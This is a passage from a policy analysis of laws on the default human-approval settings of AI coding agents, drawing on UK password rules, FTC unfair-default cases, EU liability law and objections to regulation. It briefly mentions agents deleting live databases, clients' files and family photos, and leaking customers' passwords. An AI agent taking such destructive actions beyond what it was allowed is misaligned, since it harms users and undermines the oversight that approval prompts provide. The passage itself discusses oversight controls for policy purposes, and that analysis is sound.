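The UK already has a legal minimum for one default, the password on consumer connected devices. Since 29 April 2024, regulations made under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have required these passwords to be unique to each product or chosen by the user. Easily guessed passwords, such as those that count upwards from one unit to the next, don't qualify. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

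The UK's ban on default passwords in smart devices began as voluntary advice. In 2018 a government code of practice told manufacturers not to use them, ETSI turned the code into a European standard in 2020, and the legal duty took effect in 2024. The UK's AI security code has also become an ETSI standard. If a legal duty again took four years to follow, a rule on approval settings would arrive around 2029, by which time agent products may look very different.

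The password law doesn't cover a coding agent that someone downloads onto a laptop, but it shows that a legislature can prohibit an unsafe default without dictating the rest of the product. Several differences make an approval default harder to regulate:

- **Checking.** An inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords. An agent is harder to test, because a well-behaved model may never attempt the dangerous action.
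- **Demand.** Nobody wants to share a password with every other owner of the same camera. Many people do want an agent that interrupts them less.
- **Effect.** A unique password blocks attackers who try the factory password, whether or not the owner is paying attention. An approval prompt works only if somebody reads it.
- **Boundaries.** Everyone can recognise a password. Whether an action is high-impact may depend on what a database contains.

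A legislature could reduce these difficulties by regulating a few actions that are easy to recognise. For example, it could require an agent in its starting mode to get a person's agreement before deleting data on another machine or sending data to an address the user has not approved. The rule would miss some high-impact actions, such as sending a harmful email to an existing contact, but an inspector could use the fresh-installation test to check compliance.

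### Unfair defaults in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against insecure defaults without a law specifically about them. It can challenge a business practice as unfair if the practice causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

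The closest precedent is the FTC's 2011 case against Frostwire, which made a file-sharing app for Android phones. The FTC alleged that the app's default settings made users' photos, videos and documents public as soon as they installed it and set it up. Users could change those settings, but the FTC treated the default itself as unfair. Frostwire settled, and the order barred it from using defaults that shared such files. An agent whose default mode lets it send private files anywhere without asking would raise much the same concern.

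In 2016 the router maker ASUS settled a similar case. The FTC alleged that its setup wizard for sharing files over the internet preselected "limitless access rights", which let strangers open the files without a password, and didn't give people enough information to choose. Attackers got into more than 12,900 storage devices connected to ASUS routers. ASUS agreed to independent security audits for 20 years. The case supports the minimum approval default's rule that a preselected option on a setup screen counts as the vendor's choice.

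This power also has limits. Both companies settled, so neither case produced a court ruling on defaults. In 2017 a federal judge dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim against D-Link, another router maker, because the agency had not identified actual harm to consumers. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order's demand for a reasonable security programme was too vague to enforce. An order that names a default, like Frostwire's, avoids that vagueness.

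An FTC case over an agent would probably depend on whether users could reasonably have avoided the harm and what they gained in return. A clear warning would help the vendor argue that the harm was avoidable. To show that users benefited, Anthropic could cite its finding that auto mode's check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. A vendor that removed prompts without adding another control could not make that argument.

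State laws on AI are mostly about other matters:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates to 1 January 2027, also concerns safety at frontier developers.
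- An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, covers discrimination when employers use AI in decisions such as hiring.

None of these three sets a starting mode for an agent, but California has written a default into another AI law. Under that law, companies that offer companion chatbots must by default remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. State legislators are evidently willing to regulate an AI product's settings when those settings are simple to describe.

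| Law | Applies from | What it requires of defaults | Minimum for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | A secure default configuration | Not expressly |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 and August 2028 | Nothing; people must be able to oversee high-risk systems | Only for biometric matches |
| GDPR, Article 25 | 2018 | Only necessary personal data | No |
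| UK password regulations | April 2024 | No shared or easily guessed passwords | No |
| US FTC Act | Long in force | No unfair practices, judged case by case | No |

### Liability instead of a rule

Governments could also let vendors choose the default and hold them liable for the harm it causes. In the game, vendors keep strict defaults without any agreement once they bear more than half of the losses. Liability raises their share and leaves them free to find the cheapest protection, whether that is a prompt, a sandbox or a better model. A vendor whose automated check prevented more harm than human approval would pay less in compensation, whereas a fixed rule would require it to keep the prompt.

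The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, so it covers the browser-based agents that the Cyber Resilience Act usually doesn't cover. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

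The directive also requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. Once the secure-default duty applies, an agent with an unlawful default could expose its vendor to fines and make it easier for victims to win compensation. Vendors can't exclude this liability by contract. Clicking to accept responsibility before using an unsupervised mode would not waive an injured person's claim, though a court could reduce compensation if the person's own fault contributed to the damage.

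However, the directive doesn't cover most of the harm that coding agents typically do. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes someone's family photos | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Deletes the shop's live database | No, because the data is professional |
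| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, for the same reason |
| Leaks the shop's customers' passwords | Not for the leak alone |

The shop's customers could seek compensation under the GDPR, but normally from the shop, since it controls their data. The shop would then have to recover the money from the vendor under a contract that the vendor probably wrote. That raises the operator's share of losses and barely changes the vendor's, even though the vendor set the default. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some other claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

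In the United States, a business that loses money because of faulty software usually has to rely on its contract, which may limit what the vendor owes. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a case like PocketOS, the vendor could not use that defence, but it could still argue that the hosting company's access key, or the customer's failure to protect it, caused the loss.

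Liability claims can also be hard to prove. As the PocketOS case showed, it can be hard to establish even which approval mode an agent was using, and a freelancer who loses a week's work is unlikely to pay a lawyer to find out. Logs of each action, the mode in force and who had changed it would make such claims cheaper to pursue, which is another reason to require logging.

Liability suits harm that is large, traceable and easy to value. It does little about leaked passwords, because many people each suffer a small loss and may never learn which agent caused it. Rules that apply before harm occurs are more effective for actions that risk such leaks.

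### Objections to regulating approval defaults

#### Rules freeze a changing technology

Legislators might require human approval just as automated checks become better than people. There is already some evidence for this objection, since Anthropic's check outperformed its human testers. A 2025 law requiring a person to approve every shell command would have made auto mode unlawful as a default and might have increased harm.

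The objection is much weaker against laws that require a result. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to set "objective-oriented and technology-neutral" requirements, and manufacturers that don't follow the technical standards can prove compliance another way. The UK put its password rule in secondary legislation, which ministers can amend without a new Act.

A rule that specifically requires a person's approval is more likely to go out of date. The rule could let a vendor use another control by default for an action once independent tests had shown that the control prevented at least as much harm, including accidents. Anthropic's own figures would not meet this standard. Keeping the approval prompt for deletions and contact with outside parties until that evidence exists places little burden on users, since they can switch it off.

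#### Rules favour large firms

Paperwork is harder for a team of five to handle than for a company with a legal department. ENISA's survey of small and medium-sized manufacturers in early 2026 found that a firm's size was the most consistent influence on how far along it was in preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act, according to the Commission's minutes. The EU has made some allowances, including simplified documentation for the smallest firms and no fines if they miss the 24-hour deadline for early warnings.

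Changing an approval default costs far less than documenting a product's whole security, and one person could run most of the fresh-installation test. Building a sandbox good enough that a strict default doesn't overwhelm users with prompts is expensive, however, and large vendors do have an advantage there.

A common legal minimum could also protect small vendors that ship cautious agents. They now risk losing customers to larger rivals with looser approval settings, but that risk would shrink if those rivals had to meet the same minimum. The firm with the most to lose would be a small one whose main selling point is an agent that never asks for approval.

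#### Rules produce box-ticking prompts

Europe's cookie banners show how a consent rule can fail. EU law requires websites to get consent before storing most tracking files on a visitor's device, and many sites responded with pop-ups that people dismiss without reading. An agent vendor could likewise comply with an approval rule in name only, by asking about everything in technical language and recording each click as human oversight. It might even use those clicks to shift blame to the user.

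A short list of actions should help, though Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts may not be enough.

A regulator could check whether approval prompts lead users to refuse harmful requests. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to "apply effective and regular tests" to their products, and a standard for agents could include a trial in which ordinary users see a few harmful requests among routine ones. If users approved nearly all the harmful requests, the vendor would have to redesign its prompts or add another control. Nobody has yet settled what refusal rate would be good enough.
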